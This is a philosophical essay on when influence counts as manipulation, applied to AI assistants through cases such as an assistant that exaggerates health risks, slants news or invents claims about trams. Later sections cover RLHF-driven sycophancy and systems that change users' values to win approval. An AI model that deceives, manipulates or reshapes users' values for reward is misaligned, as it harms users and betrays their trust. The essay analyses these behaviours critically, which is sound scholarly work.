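Even if the user gives her later self most of the weight, and moving comes out better both before and after, the assistant was not entitled to slant the facts. That weighing compares two lives she could lead, and the assistant could have described both to her honestly.

Pettigrew's test can partly account for how someone was influenced. He says we should ask people whether they are glad they were nudged, as well as whether they are glad of their choice, because some people would rather make their own mistakes. Suppose the user dislikes being misled, and this takes two points off moving at both times. Moving then scores 7 − 4*w* and beats staying only if *w* is below one sixth. But moving after honest advice still scores 9 − 4*w*, two points more whatever the weights. If honest advice would also have led her to move, the slanting only made things worse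 for her.

Slanting its advice could improve her score only if honest advice would have led her to stay. The assistant might then argue that she was giving her future self too little weight. But it would be overruling her on the one matter Pettigrew leaves largely to her, and hiding that it had done so. He thinks even a government should nearly always defer to a citizen's view of how much her future counts, unless she formed it on misleading evidence.

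There may be a case for even more restraint. In *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, MacDonald and Duarte d'Almeida reject Akhlaghi's proposal that people have a special right to make transformative choices for themselves and so discover who they will become. But they agree with him that interfering in such choices, even by rational persuasion, is justified much less often than we think. If a friend needs a good reason just to argue with a woman about whether she should emigrate, an AI assistant needs a far better reason to mislead her about it.

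An honest assistant could still use Pettigrew's idea. It could tell the user that emigrants' values often change, and that she may come to care less about the people she leaves behind. It could show her reports from contented emigrants, from people who came home, and from people who never left. Then it could ask her how much weight the values she might come to hold should have relative to the ones she holds now.

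## The view that only informed endorsement counts

The third position gives weight to a person's approval only when she gives it under good conditions. In its simplest form, an influence is acceptable if she approves of both the result and the method, knows how the method worked, and is in a fit state to judge. Carter excluded consent that depends on missing information, and Chwang said that consent needs a legitimate cause. The accounts below try to specify exactly which conditions are good enough, which neither of them did.

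A person's actual verdict comes too late to guide an influencer, so he might go by what she *would* say under good conditions. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, meaning what a person would agree to under specified conditions, whether or not anyone asks her.

### Enoch on hypothetical consent

An unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, which normally requires consent. It seems to matter that she would have agreed if she had been awake. The philosopher David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends this view against two objections. The first is that consent is a power people have to use, so consent that nobody gave can't permit a transfusion. The second is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the case for treatment. If the patient would have agreed because she wants to live, her wish to live seems to be reason enough to treat her.

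Enoch answers the second doubt by pointing out that the patient might have agreed for many reasons, such as fear of death, blind trust in doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in all these cases, but not if she would have refused, then what matters is that she would have agreed, whatever her reason.

Enoch's answer to the first doubt depends on why we want people's consent. We may replace a real response with an imagined one only if the imagined one serves the same purpose, and Enoch thinks consent protects two things. One is *non-alienation*, which means living in keeping with one's deep commitments. The other is *sovereignty*, which means having the last say. When his daughter refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments, but how much salt he eats is still his decision.

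Enoch compares two more unconscious patients who would have refused the transfusion, a Christian Scientist who rejects it on religious grounds and a man who is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks treating the Christian Scientist is more troubling, because her refusal would express a commitment she identifies with, whereas the man may see his fear as something to overcome. Enoch thinks this difference would remain even if she turned out to be perfectly happy about the transfusion, so he does not explain it by whether each patient will be grateful afterwards.

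He concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes replace real consent where non-alienation is at stake, but never where sovereignty is. The imagined conditions should bring out a person's deep commitments and filter out desires she feels alienated from. His daughter cannot justify keeping the salt by saying that he would give it up if he thought harder.

### Christman on how a person came by a value

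In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, the philosopher John Christman thinks that whether a value is a person's own depends partly on how she acquired it. His example is a woman who remains devoted to revolutionary activities only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, which she has forgotten. If she would disavow her devotion on learning how it arose, she is not autonomous with respect to it.

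Christman's first version of the condition, from 1991, concerned how a desire develops. As quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), it holds that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Nothing may have inhibited her self-reflection, and it must have been minimally rational and free of self-deception.

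Christman later decided that this was the wrong test. Someone may think her upbringing was too strict and still accept the character it gave her. Under the revised condition, she is autonomous with respect to a trait if she would not feel deeply alienated from it when she reflected on it in light of how it developed. Being alienated from a trait means feeling constrained by it and wanting to reject it. Christman adds that she must be able to change any traits she feels alienated from, and that nothing may distort her reflection in a way that fixes its result in advance.

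Under the revised condition, a person no longer has to endorse the process that gave her a value. She can keep the value as her own and still condemn whoever gave it to her. Christman's condition therefore helps us decide whether to take her present values seriously, but not whether anyone was entitled to produce them.

Even for the first purpose, it may be too lenient. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, argues that Christman wavers between excluding all alienation and excluding only deep alienation. Excluding all of it would demand more harmony than most people have, while excluding only deep alienation would count people as autonomous even when they are badly divided about a trait, as long as they don't repudiate it.

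### Preferences about how preferences change

A person can care about how her preferences change as well as what they become. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish meta-preferences, which are about what one's preferences are or will be, from preference-change preferences, which are about how one's preferences form. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives an example of a meta-preference. One of its two writers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. He might also have a preference-change preference, such as being happy to acquire the taste by trying good mushroom dishes but unhappy to acquire it through hypnosis.

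On this view, an influence should change someone's preferences only by means she would accept. Ashton and Franklin apply this criterion to recommender systems, which choose what to show people online. They reject remedies that merely stop a recommender from changing its users' preferences, since users welcome some of the changes. If a recommender could predict an item's effect on a user, it should instead ask her, before showing the item, whether she is comfortable with that effect. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it.

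Asking people beforehand makes process endorsement close to ordinary consent, which avoids most of the problems with later approval. But it requires knowing in advance how a system's recommendations will affect people, and it won't work for influences that fail once people know about them.

### Tarsney's and Ammann's criteria for AI

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a criterion that we can apply without knowing whether an AI system has beliefs or intentions. He calls a statement manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move her beliefs further from what she would endorse under those conditions.

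A person is in semi-ideal conditions when someone has presented her with all the relevant information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, and she has had enough time to deliberate, given how hard the question is. She endorses a belief or choice, in Tarsney's sense, if in these conditions she would regard it as rational or otherwise appropriate for her in her actual circumstances. Tarsney does not assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions.

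For choices, Tarsney compares what the person would have chosen if the system had said nothing with what its statement tends to make her choose. The statement is manipulative if she would judge the second option worse under semi-ideal conditions. The test depends on which choice the statement tends to produce, not on how it does so. The influence does not have to be hidden to count as manipulative, and Tarsney does not object to a system merely because people follow its advice without deliberating.

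Nora Ammann does the reverse and looks only at the process. Ammann's workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In one example, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something. He goes to concerts and listens attentively for weeks, until he loves jazz. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up loving jazz, so the result can't explain why only Elsa's change seems illegitimate.

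Ammann's explanation is that a change is more legitimate the more the person determines the process herself, and the more she can slow, stop or redirect it. Finley's case falls between Daniel's and Elsa's. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows Finley many videos about it. Finley could have stopped watching, but had no earlier interest in jazz, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. Ammann regards the case as ambiguous and offers the criterion only as a starting point.

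### SMOKING and MOVING

The accounts give different results because they are about different things, such as a person's values, her choices or the process that changed them.

| Account | SMOKING | MOVING |
|---|---|---|
| Enoch: hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation but not sovereignty | Quitting fits her commitments, but the assistant could have asked her about its method | Moving goes against her commitments at the time, and the assistant could have asked her |
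| Christman: she would not feel deeply alienated from the value on learning its history | Met, since she wanted to stop before the assistant said anything | Met if she still values independence after reading the record |
| Franklin and colleagues: she would accept the means of changing her preferences | Mostly beside the point, since her wish to stop did not change | Not met, unless she would have accepted slanted news |
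| Tarsney: the statement does not lead her away from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions | Deceptive but not manipulative | Manipulative if she would have endorsed staying |
| Ammann: she determines the change and can correct its course | Mostly beside the point, since her values did not change | Largely not met, since she could not correct a slant she did not know about |

To see how Tarsney's account applies to SMOKING, suppose the user thinks she has a 5 per cent chance of a heart attack in the next ten years, and would put it at 10 per cent if she had seen all the evidence. The assistant convinces her that it is 40 per cent. Her estimate was 5 points too low and is now 30 points too high, so the statement is deceptive. But it also gets her to quit smoking, which she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, so it is not manipulative.

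Tarsney wants AI systems to meet strict standards on both counts, so he could still condemn the assistant. His account is less satisfying if the assistant uses a different method. Suppose it had told her nothing false but had made her feel worthless every time she mentioned a cigarette. If her beliefs stayed accurate and she quit, the assistant would have passed both of Tarsney's tests, though many people would call what it did manipulative. This is a good reason for the third position to require process endorsement too.

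If the user in SMOKING reads the record and approves of the method, she meets the conditions of the third position's simple form. She knows the true risk, has had a year to think, and judges by an aim she had all along. Only being glad to have quit would not be enough. In an example by Japa Pallikkathayil that Enoch mentions, a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent it if you took the book without asking. The user might likewise have told the assistant to frighten her if it had asked, and still resent that it didn't.

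In MOVING, the user's verdict changes with the move, and the simple form of the position doesn't specify whether her earlier or later verdict counts. This becomes a serious problem if she also comes to approve of the slanting.

### Who decides which conditions are good?

Many accounts of a person's true interests refer to what she would want after rational reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues object that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and they could reasonably ask why preferences formed through calm, informed reflection should overrule those.

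An example Christman takes from Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure* supports them. Jude is in love with his cousin Sue and breaks into cold sweats at the thought of losing her. But he is still married to someone else, and when he reflects on his feelings he mistakes them for a friend's concern, so reflection leads him away from what he most wants. Similarly, if the user in MOVING judges her life from a list of facts, she may give too much weight to rents and salaries and too little to what she feels at her mother's table.

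Tarsney limits the problem by including only information and time in his conditions. He fears that richer conditions would let developers or regulators decide what people ought to believe and want. A system might then hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects to keep people confident that vaccines are generally safe. We could put real people in something close to his conditions and find out what they endorse, though he admits that doing this for every AI model would take far too much work.

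Thin conditions are less contested, but someone still has to decide which information is relevant and in what order to present it. Sunstein's case of the patient Thomas shows how much a doctor's emphasis can matter. Thin conditions also don't exclude preferences that injustice has shaped. In work on adaptive preferences, Enoch argues that such preferences are deficient in autonomy. A woman whose society has always told her that she is unfit for a profession could read everything available, think for months and still not want to enter it. To discount her preference, we would have to judge that her society was unjust, which is the sort of judgement that Tarsney hoped to avoid.

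A better reply is to test endorsement under varied conditions instead of looking for a single best set. Christman's 2009 version of his account, which Quante quotes, similarly has the person reflect on a trait "over a variety of conditions". If the user in SMOKING approves when she is calm and when she is upset, alone and among friends, we don't need to decide which of these states is ideal. If her verdicts differ, the influencer cannot pick the conditions that favour him. People who disagree about values can accept this rule, but endorsement will then settle fewer cases.

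### When she endorses the method too

Suppose the assistant in MOVING also praised people during those months who let others push them out of a rut. The user moves, reads the record and approves of everything in it. She says cautious people like her old self need a push, and that she would want her friends to get one too. She is well informed and endorses both the outcome and the process, and she may go on doing so in every mood for the rest of her life.

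This problem is familiar from debates about free will. Harry Frankfurt held, roughly, that a person acts freely if she acts on a desire that she wants to act on. Taylor Cyr describes a popular objection: someone who was recently brainwashed could meet this condition and still seem unfree. Requiring a further layer of endorsement does not help, because a thorough manipulator can change that layer too. Ashton and Franklin concede that their own proposal has this weakness, since a recommender could first change what its users want to want and then change their preferences with their permission. Ashton and Franklin leave open how easy this would be.

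The best reply is that what counts is whether the person would have accepted the method, given the preference-change preferences she had before this influencer began to work on her. Pettigrew also consults people both before and after a nudge, but he compares whole lives, while this standard assesses only the method. The user in MOVING would presumably not have agreed to months of slanted news, so her later enthusiasm for being pushed cannot make that method legitimate.

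A person's earlier preferences can be a poor test of whether an influence was legitimate, though. A woman who grew up in a strict sect may want nothing ever to shake her faith. If a friend shows her good evidence against one of its teachings and she changes her mind, he has changed her in a way she would have rejected beforehand, but it would be absurd to call him a manipulator. A defender can answer that only influence other than rational persuasion needs the approval of her earlier self, because with rational persuasion she can assess the evidence for herself and is free to walk away. This restriction is sensible, but it means we have to look at the method of influence before we know whether her endorsement matters.

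Her earlier preferences may also come from earlier manipulation, perhaps by the sect, and there was never a time when no one had influenced her. But using the earlier date is only meant to stop an influencer from setting the standard by which others will judge him.

### Is the test circular?

It is circular to say that an influence is manipulative if the person would not endorse it under good conditions, and that conditions are good only if nobody has manipulated her. To find out whether the assistant manipulated the user in MOVING, we would first have to know whether her approval was free of manipulation. Franklin and colleagues come close to this problem when they say that people have strong reason to prefer means of changing preferences that are "not manipulative", since we still need to know which means those are.

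The third position need not be circular. Someone who holds it can take a definition of manipulation from elsewhere, for instance from Noggle, and use endorsement only to decide when manipulation is acceptable. The requirement that conditions be free of manipulation then means that nobody should manipulate the user again while the user is judging the record. However, this version leaves the account of manipulation to those who study methods.

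Anyone who wants to define manipulation by endorsement has to describe good conditions without using the idea. Tarsney does this by mentioning only information and time. Christman does it with a list of things that distort reflection:

- drugs that prevent settled concentration;
- torture or intimidation that keeps a person from considering alternatives;
- an education that severely limits her chances to raise questions.

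We can recognise all of these without a theory of manipulation. But Christman's list is open-ended, and we need a principle to decide whether months of slanted news belong on it. He suggests one when he says that such factors "guarantee that the self-appraisal in question has a particular result". Slanted news doesn't guarantee a particular result, so we might loosen the principle a little and ask whether the person would have approved even if the influence had served her badly by the standards she held beforehand. If she would have, we learn very little from her approval.

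The user in SMOKING does well on this version. If the assistant had used false figures to frighten her out of a harmless pleasure such as her morning coffee, she would probably have been furious when she read the record. Her approval therefore depends on what the assistant got her to do. The user in MOVING, by contrast, would probably have come to approve of any city in which she had settled, even one that suited her earlier values very badly.

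This view also discounts the gladness of parents, who would usually have been glad of whatever child they had, and some people will think that too strict. But a friend who described parenthood to them fairly doesn't need their gladness to excuse his influence, because he did nothing wrong.

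## Whether an AI system can manipulate without human intentions

We applied the definitions of manipulation to SMOKING by imagining a human adviser in the assistant's place. The assistant may not have the intentions or beliefs that several definitions require. If it doesn't, it is unclear whether it manipulated the user, and whom she would be excusing if she decided she didn't mind.

### Manipulators who don't know their own motives

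Even among people, manipulation doesn't always involve a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two philosophers who make this point. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only the aim, which may be unconscious, of getting someone to do what he wants, and recklessness about how he does it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she thinks show her too little attention. The gifts seem designed to make them feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne thinks people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to.

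We say that small children manipulate their parents, even though the children may be too young to have complicated intentions about other people's feelings. That would be hard to explain if we denied that Joan manipulates anyone.

These cases aren't enough to show that a machine can manipulate. Baron's manipulator still has an aim, and Joan presumably has a motive that she hides from herself. The cases show that someone can manipulate without being aware of her aim or motive, but not that she can do so without having one.

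### NOTIFICATIONS and TRAM

In an invented case called NOTIFICATIONS, an app tests thousands of automatically generated messages and keeps those that bring people back most often. It ends up sending users messages late in the evening that suggest their friends are having fun without them. Nobody at the company wrote these messages or knows that they work by making lonely people anxious.

In TRAM, a campaign group instructs a language model to turn a user against a new tram line, without saying how. The user mentions that her father is ill. The model tells her that the trams will hold up ambulances, which the evidence does not support, and she changes her mind.

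Nobody chose the method in either case. But the campaigners set out to change this user's mind and didn't care how the model did it, so on Baron's account they are probably manipulating her. The company also wanted to influence people, but it is harder to say whether anyone there was reckless.

### If manipulation requires intent

In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm treats manipulativeness as a vice for which we can hold someone responsible. A self-driving car is a limited kind of agent because it gets from one place to another by itself, but it can't act on moral reasons or answer for what it does. Nyholm therefore says that technologies can influence people in a "manipulation-like" way. He compares this to a robot that copies the facial expressions of an emotion without feeling it.

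He adds that people and machines can manipulate someone together. Even when a system runs by itself for a while, people design, monitor and update it, and decide whether to keep using it. This describes TRAM well, because the model supplied the method for a goal set by the campaigners.

In NOTIFICATIONS it is less clear that any member of the team had a manipulative intention. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, looks for one in three places and does not find it:

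- The company. Most philosophers who write about group intentions reduce them to the intentions of individuals, and a company controls its public statements too carefully for us to infer much from them.
- The employees. A harm may be foreseeable for the company as a whole even though no single employee could have foreseen it, and nobody can intend what they could not foresee.
- The algorithm. Whether algorithms have intentions at all is highly controversial.

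If Graff is right that manipulation requires intent, then NOTIFICATIONS may not be manipulation, though we could still object to it. But the user would have had exactly the same experience if a cynical employee had written the message, and it would be odd if she could complain of manipulation only in that case.

### If the effect on people is enough

We could instead ignore intent and look only at the effects on people. According to Nyholm, Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey hold that a technology has deceived people if it leaves them with false ideas, whether or not it can intend anything.

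This covers too much when applied to manipulation. Jessica Pepp and colleagues give a counterexample in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). Daniel has been sober for three months and has left a partner he used to drink with. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his ex and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him.

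Pepp and colleagues therefore add a condition. Influence that bypasses someone's rational decision-making is manipulation only if its tendency to do so partly explains why it occurs. The stranger's face doesn't meet this condition, because its effect on people like Daniel doesn't explain why it looks the way it does. In a contrasting case, an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to suggest videos that users will find interesting. The algorithm learns that people keep watching if it shows them propaganda calling for insurrection, together with advertisements for guns. The engineer never intended this, but the algorithm shows the videos partly because they keep people watching against their better judgement. Pepp and colleagues conclude that the algorithm itself is the manipulator.

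There is debate about how literally to take this. The Stanford entry cites Pepp and colleagues for the more cautious view that manipulation in the fullest sense requires intent, while machines manipulate in a looser sense. In their paper, they also consider speaking *as if* machines manipulate, and ask what purpose the concept should serve. If it should help us notice and prevent a certain kind of influence, there is a good case for extending it to machines.

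Graff objects that we often can't explain why a complex algorithm produced a particular output. This matters less for NOTIFICATIONS, where we know that the message survived because people came back, though not whether they came back because it made them anxious or because it told them something useful. The company could find out by sending some users an equally informative message without the hint about being left out. If far fewer of them return, the hint explains the message's success.

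TRAM is harder to classify. The model may have made the claim about ambulances because it would work on a worried daughter, or because people often say such things about trams. On this account, the claim would be manipulation only if the first explanation were true.

### Klenk on indifference to reasons

By the philosopher Michael Klenk's 2021 definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, without caring whether his method reveals any reasons she has for it. We can test for this by asking whether he would have used the method even if it had shown her no such reasons. For example, reminders from the meditation app Headspace are manipulative if its makers send them only because they increase use of the app, rather than because they show users a reason to meditate.

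This still mentions an aim. A later statement of the view, *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024), replaces aims with functions. A web page that makes a subscription hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, even if no designer meant to trap them. Klenk also replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because the older word suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan carefully.

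On Klenk's account, both of our cases count as manipulation, because the app keeps whatever brings people back and the model uses whatever changes the user's mind. Suppose the model had instead used only sound arguments against the tram line, because it estimated that these would work best on her. Klenk would still call this manipulation. He says the same of Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters good arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election.

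This is difficult to accept, because giving the user sound arguments is rational persuasion. The model would have lied to a more gullible user, which is a reason to worry about what it will do next, but that doesn't show that it manipulated this user.

Klenk's account also risks classifying every AI system as manipulative. In 2021 he suggested that machines might be unable to aim at revealing reasons, because most of them could not even grasp causes. If so, the assistant in HONEST ADVICE manipulated the patient even though it described the evidence fairly, which can't be right. His later appeal to functions can avoid this result. If developers trained the assistant to set out evidence fairly, and kept using it because it does so, then the purpose of revealing reasons explains its method, regardless of what it understands. Klenk acknowledges that it is still a key challenge to avoid classifying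 too much generative AI as manipulative.

### Looking for intent in behaviour

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, study manipulation that a system's designers did not intend. They don't offer a single definition, but describe four axes along which definitions vary:

- incentives: whether the system receives more reward in training if it changes people's behaviour, beliefs or feelings;
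- intent: whether it acts on such an incentive systematically rather than by accident;
- covertness: how far people are unaware of the way it is trying to change them;
- harm: whether the influence leaves them worse off.

Researchers can find incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from a system's actions to their effects and from there to its reward. The system has an incentive to influence someone if a path to the reward runs through her state of mind. In NOTIFICATIONS, a path runs from the message through the user's anxiety to her return, which counts as success for the system. A system can have such an incentive without manipulating anyone, because it may never learn to exploit it.

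That is why Carroll and colleagues include intent. They say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. They stress that they are not claiming anything about whether the system has a mind or moral status. One of them, Henry Ashton, had earlier proposed a test based on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Another approach is to change the situation and see whether the system adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence.

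The app in NOTIFICATIONS meets some of these conditions. The first time it sends the hint, it is only running a test, and Carroll and colleagues would regard any harm as accidental. Once the app has kept the message because it works, the influence is systematic. If the hint stopped bringing users back, the app would switch to something else that did. But a simple program that counts return visits doesn't plan or foresee anything, so it has intent only in a very weak sense.

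The model in TRAM could have much more. Its internal picture of the world is hard to inspect, but researchers could rerun the conversation with small changes. If the user mentions a struggling shop instead of a sick father, and the model then says that trams drive shops out of business, it is probably choosing its claims for their effect on her. If it talks about ambulances whatever she says, it may only be repeating a common argument. This experiment would also help Pepp and colleagues decide what explains the claim.

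A critic could reply that real intent requires consciousness, so such tests detect only something that looks like intent. This might be right, and it would matter if we wanted to blame the model, but it matters much less for predicting whether the model will go on to exploit other people's worries.

The remaining axes, covertness and harm, raise problems familiar from human cases. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary, since someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she does not. Janice, whose father made her feel too guilty to go on holiday, fits neither description. To measure harm, we have to compare the user with how she would have been without the system, because people change anyway. For a recommender system, the alternative might be random recommendations, a competitor's product or no platform at all. In MOVING, too,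 the result depended on which alternative future we compared.

### Who answers for the influence

The Stanford entry also mentions the possibility of counting an algorithm as manipulative when and because its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from manipulating people. The table compares this with the other views.

| View | NOTIFICATIONS | TRAM | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation requires intent | Only manipulation-like, unless someone at the company intended it | The campaigners manipulate, if recklessness about the method is enough | Whoever had the intention |
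| The effect on people is enough | Manipulation | Manipulation | Left open |
| The effect must also explain the behaviour | Manipulation, if the message survived because it makes people anxious | Manipulation, if the model made its claim because of the effect on her | The company that released the system |
| Indifference to reasons | Manipulation | Manipulation, even if every argument had been sound | Left open |
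| The designer's carelessness | Manipulation, if the company took too little care | Manipulation, if the developer took too little care | The careless designer |

On the last view, if two companies released identical apps that sent identical messages, one after careful testing and the other after none, only the second app would be manipulating people. This is strange, because care seems relevant to whether we should blame the company, but not to what its app does to users.

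Graff avoids this by leaving open whether such influence is manipulation. He holds that influencing people online is pro tanto wrong if it predictably puts their autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain. The wrong is a kind of negligence, in which a company knew or should have known of the risk and did nothing to prevent it. This account fits NOTIFICATIONS, because a company that tests thousands of messages and rewards only return visits should expect some of the winning messages to exploit people's weaknesses, even if it can't predict which.

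Calling the algorithm a manipulator does not excuse the company either. Pepp and colleagues say that companies must take appropriate precautions before they release such algorithms, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for safety even when their systems behave unpredictably. So people who disagree about the word "manipulate" can largely agree that companies and designers have to act.

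Language models make it harder to divide the responsibility. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, notes that it may be unclear how much belongs to a system's developers, deployers and users. In TRAM, the campaigners are at fault for telling the model to win without setting limits. The developer is also at fault if the model readily makes things up when asked to persuade. If the campaigners had told the model to use only accurate evidence and it had ignored that instruction, more of the fault would be the developer's.

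Klenk also points out that people tend to experience a chatbot's words as if someone meant them, even when they know better, and that conversational design encourages this. In SMOKING, the human adviser acted wrongly partly by betraying the user's trust. A chatbot may be unable to betray anyone, but a company that makes it sound like a caring friend invites that trust and should make sure users can safely give it.

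The user in NOTIFICATIONS may have a complaint even if nothing counts as a manipulator. Klenk, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated. He holds that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. He argues that the same thing would have been wrong with Othello's beliefs if Iago had been a cyborg. This fits the thought that the user suffers the same thing whoever or whatever wrote the message. But we would still have to show that the message treats her unjustly, which depends on what companies owe their users.

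If the user in TRAM later decides that she doesn't mind, she is excusing the campaigners and the developer, not the model.

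## AI systems trained to win people's approval

When someone decides she doesn't mind how another person influenced her, her decision usually affects only the two of them. If the influence came from an AI system trained on people's approval, her decision also affects other users, because training makes the system more likely to treat them in whatever way won her approval.

### Two ways to raise a score

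Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the system's answers and say which they prefer. Developers use these judgements to build a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a new answer. They repeatedly adjust the system so that its answers score higher. Some companies also use ordinary users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up.

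An AI system can raise its approval score either by helping a person more or by changing her, so that she believes an answer is better than it is or comes to want what the system can easily provide. The score doesn't record why she approved.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But in training, people were more satisfied when the assistant soothed their worries about their health than when it urged them to eat better. So it soothes Alice, and she goes back to eating fast food without guilt. She is truly satisfied, though her earlier self would have been horrified. The assistant doesn't need to plan to change her, because training keeps whatever behavior scores well, just as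 the app in NOTIFICATIONS kept the messages that brought people back.

Agreeing with people is often the easiest way to win their approval. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces it to people's preferences rather than to a fault in how the reward model learns from them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises when training increases it. Roughly, training pushes a system towards agreement if, among the answers it would already give, those that endorse the user's belief earn a higher reward on average than the rest.

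### A model in which the person's values change

Researchers usually describe this kind of training with a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward. This works if the standard of success stays the same, but Alice's assistant changed her standard.

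Carroll and colleagues therefore let the reward function vary. Their model, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has five parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of states of mind that the person can be in, which cover anything that affects how she scores events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a set of actions open to the system;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state of the world and of her mind, given the present ones and the system's action;
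- a reward function for each state of mind, which gives the score that she would assign to any step if she were in that state.

Whatever her state of mind, she can score any step, so she can judge now what will happen to her after she changes, and later judge what happened before.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it does nothing, he stays as he was originally or goes back to it. He scores each action as follows:

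| Bob's state of mind | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Converted | −100 | 100 |

Before his conversion, Bob never wants to see this material, even if he came to believe it, but after it he always wants to see it, even if he stopped believing it. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so someone has to choose which set the system should follow.

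### Whose values should score each step?

Suppose Bob starts in his original state and the system acts three times. The table compares doing nothing each time with showing him conspiracy theories each time, under four objectives that Carroll and colleagues consider.

| Values that score each step | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| His initial values | 30 | −300 |
| His current values at that step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
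| His final values | 30 | 300 |
| The values he would have had without the system | 30 | −300 |

Judging by final values corresponds to the retrospective-endorsement test, since the values the person ends up with are used to score everything that led up to them. By this standard the system should convert Bob, and Carroll and colleagues say the objective gives it carte blanche to influence him. The system would convert him even if it could act only once, because the converted Bob would score that step at 100 and the original Bob would score doing nothing at 10. Requiring process endorsement would not prevent this, since the converted Bob gives his 100 to the act of showing him the material.

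Later approval is also more dangerous as an objective for an AI system than as a test of whether influence was legitimate. Someone who uses the test to excuse a teacher only checks whether the student approves, but a system that maximises final approval selects whichever influence will produce the most of it.

Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to this objective because raters judge an answer after reading it. The comparison is loose, since reading one answer seldom changes what a person values, and they also list RLHF under another objective that looks only one step ahead. The comparison fits better when a system deals with the same person for months, as the assistant in MOVING did.

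Judging by current values seems to respect the person at every moment. Carroll and colleagues think it comes closest to how many recommender systems work, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. In Bob's case, though, it only briefly delays the problem. Over two steps, converting him scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, but from the third step onwards converting him scores higher.

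A system that serves Bob's initial values protects him from being turned into a conspiracy theorist, but if he is already one when the system starts, it will work to keep him one. If he then changes his mind by chance, it will convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He would hate being one, but a system that served his initial values would keep encouraging him for as long as it ran.

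A system that aims to satisfy the values Bob would have had without it avoids lock-in if he would have changed his mind anyway. But Derek would have kept his ambition if nobody had interfered, so the system would still push him into a life he hates. A system with this objective also wouldn't help people develop in ways they could not have managed alone. Ashton and Franklin similarly object that a recommender system may trap someone with a preference she doesn't want if it stops her from acquiring one she does.

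### When caution means doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues examine four more objectives. One scores outcomes by the person's current values but allows only policies that leave the person's mind to develop as it would have without the system. This is safe, but in most of their examples it permits only inaction. Another has the system plan only one step ahead. A third evaluates outcomes from a single state of mind that is treated as correct, so someone has to decide which one.

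The fourth is their own proposal, ParetoUD. A policy passes only if, in every state of mind she could reach, the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. The system then picks a passing policy that can't be improved for one state of mind without making it worse for another. For Bob, only doing nothing passes, because his original self scores three rounds of conspiracy theories at −300. In MOVING, the user preferred staying before she moved, so steering her abroad fails too.

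These are good results, but the rule can also block help that people would later welcome. Carroll and colleagues imagine Diana, tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. The paper gives Diana the same scores as Bob. Under ParetoUD, the trainer therefore leaves her on the couch, though many people would think a nudge acceptable.

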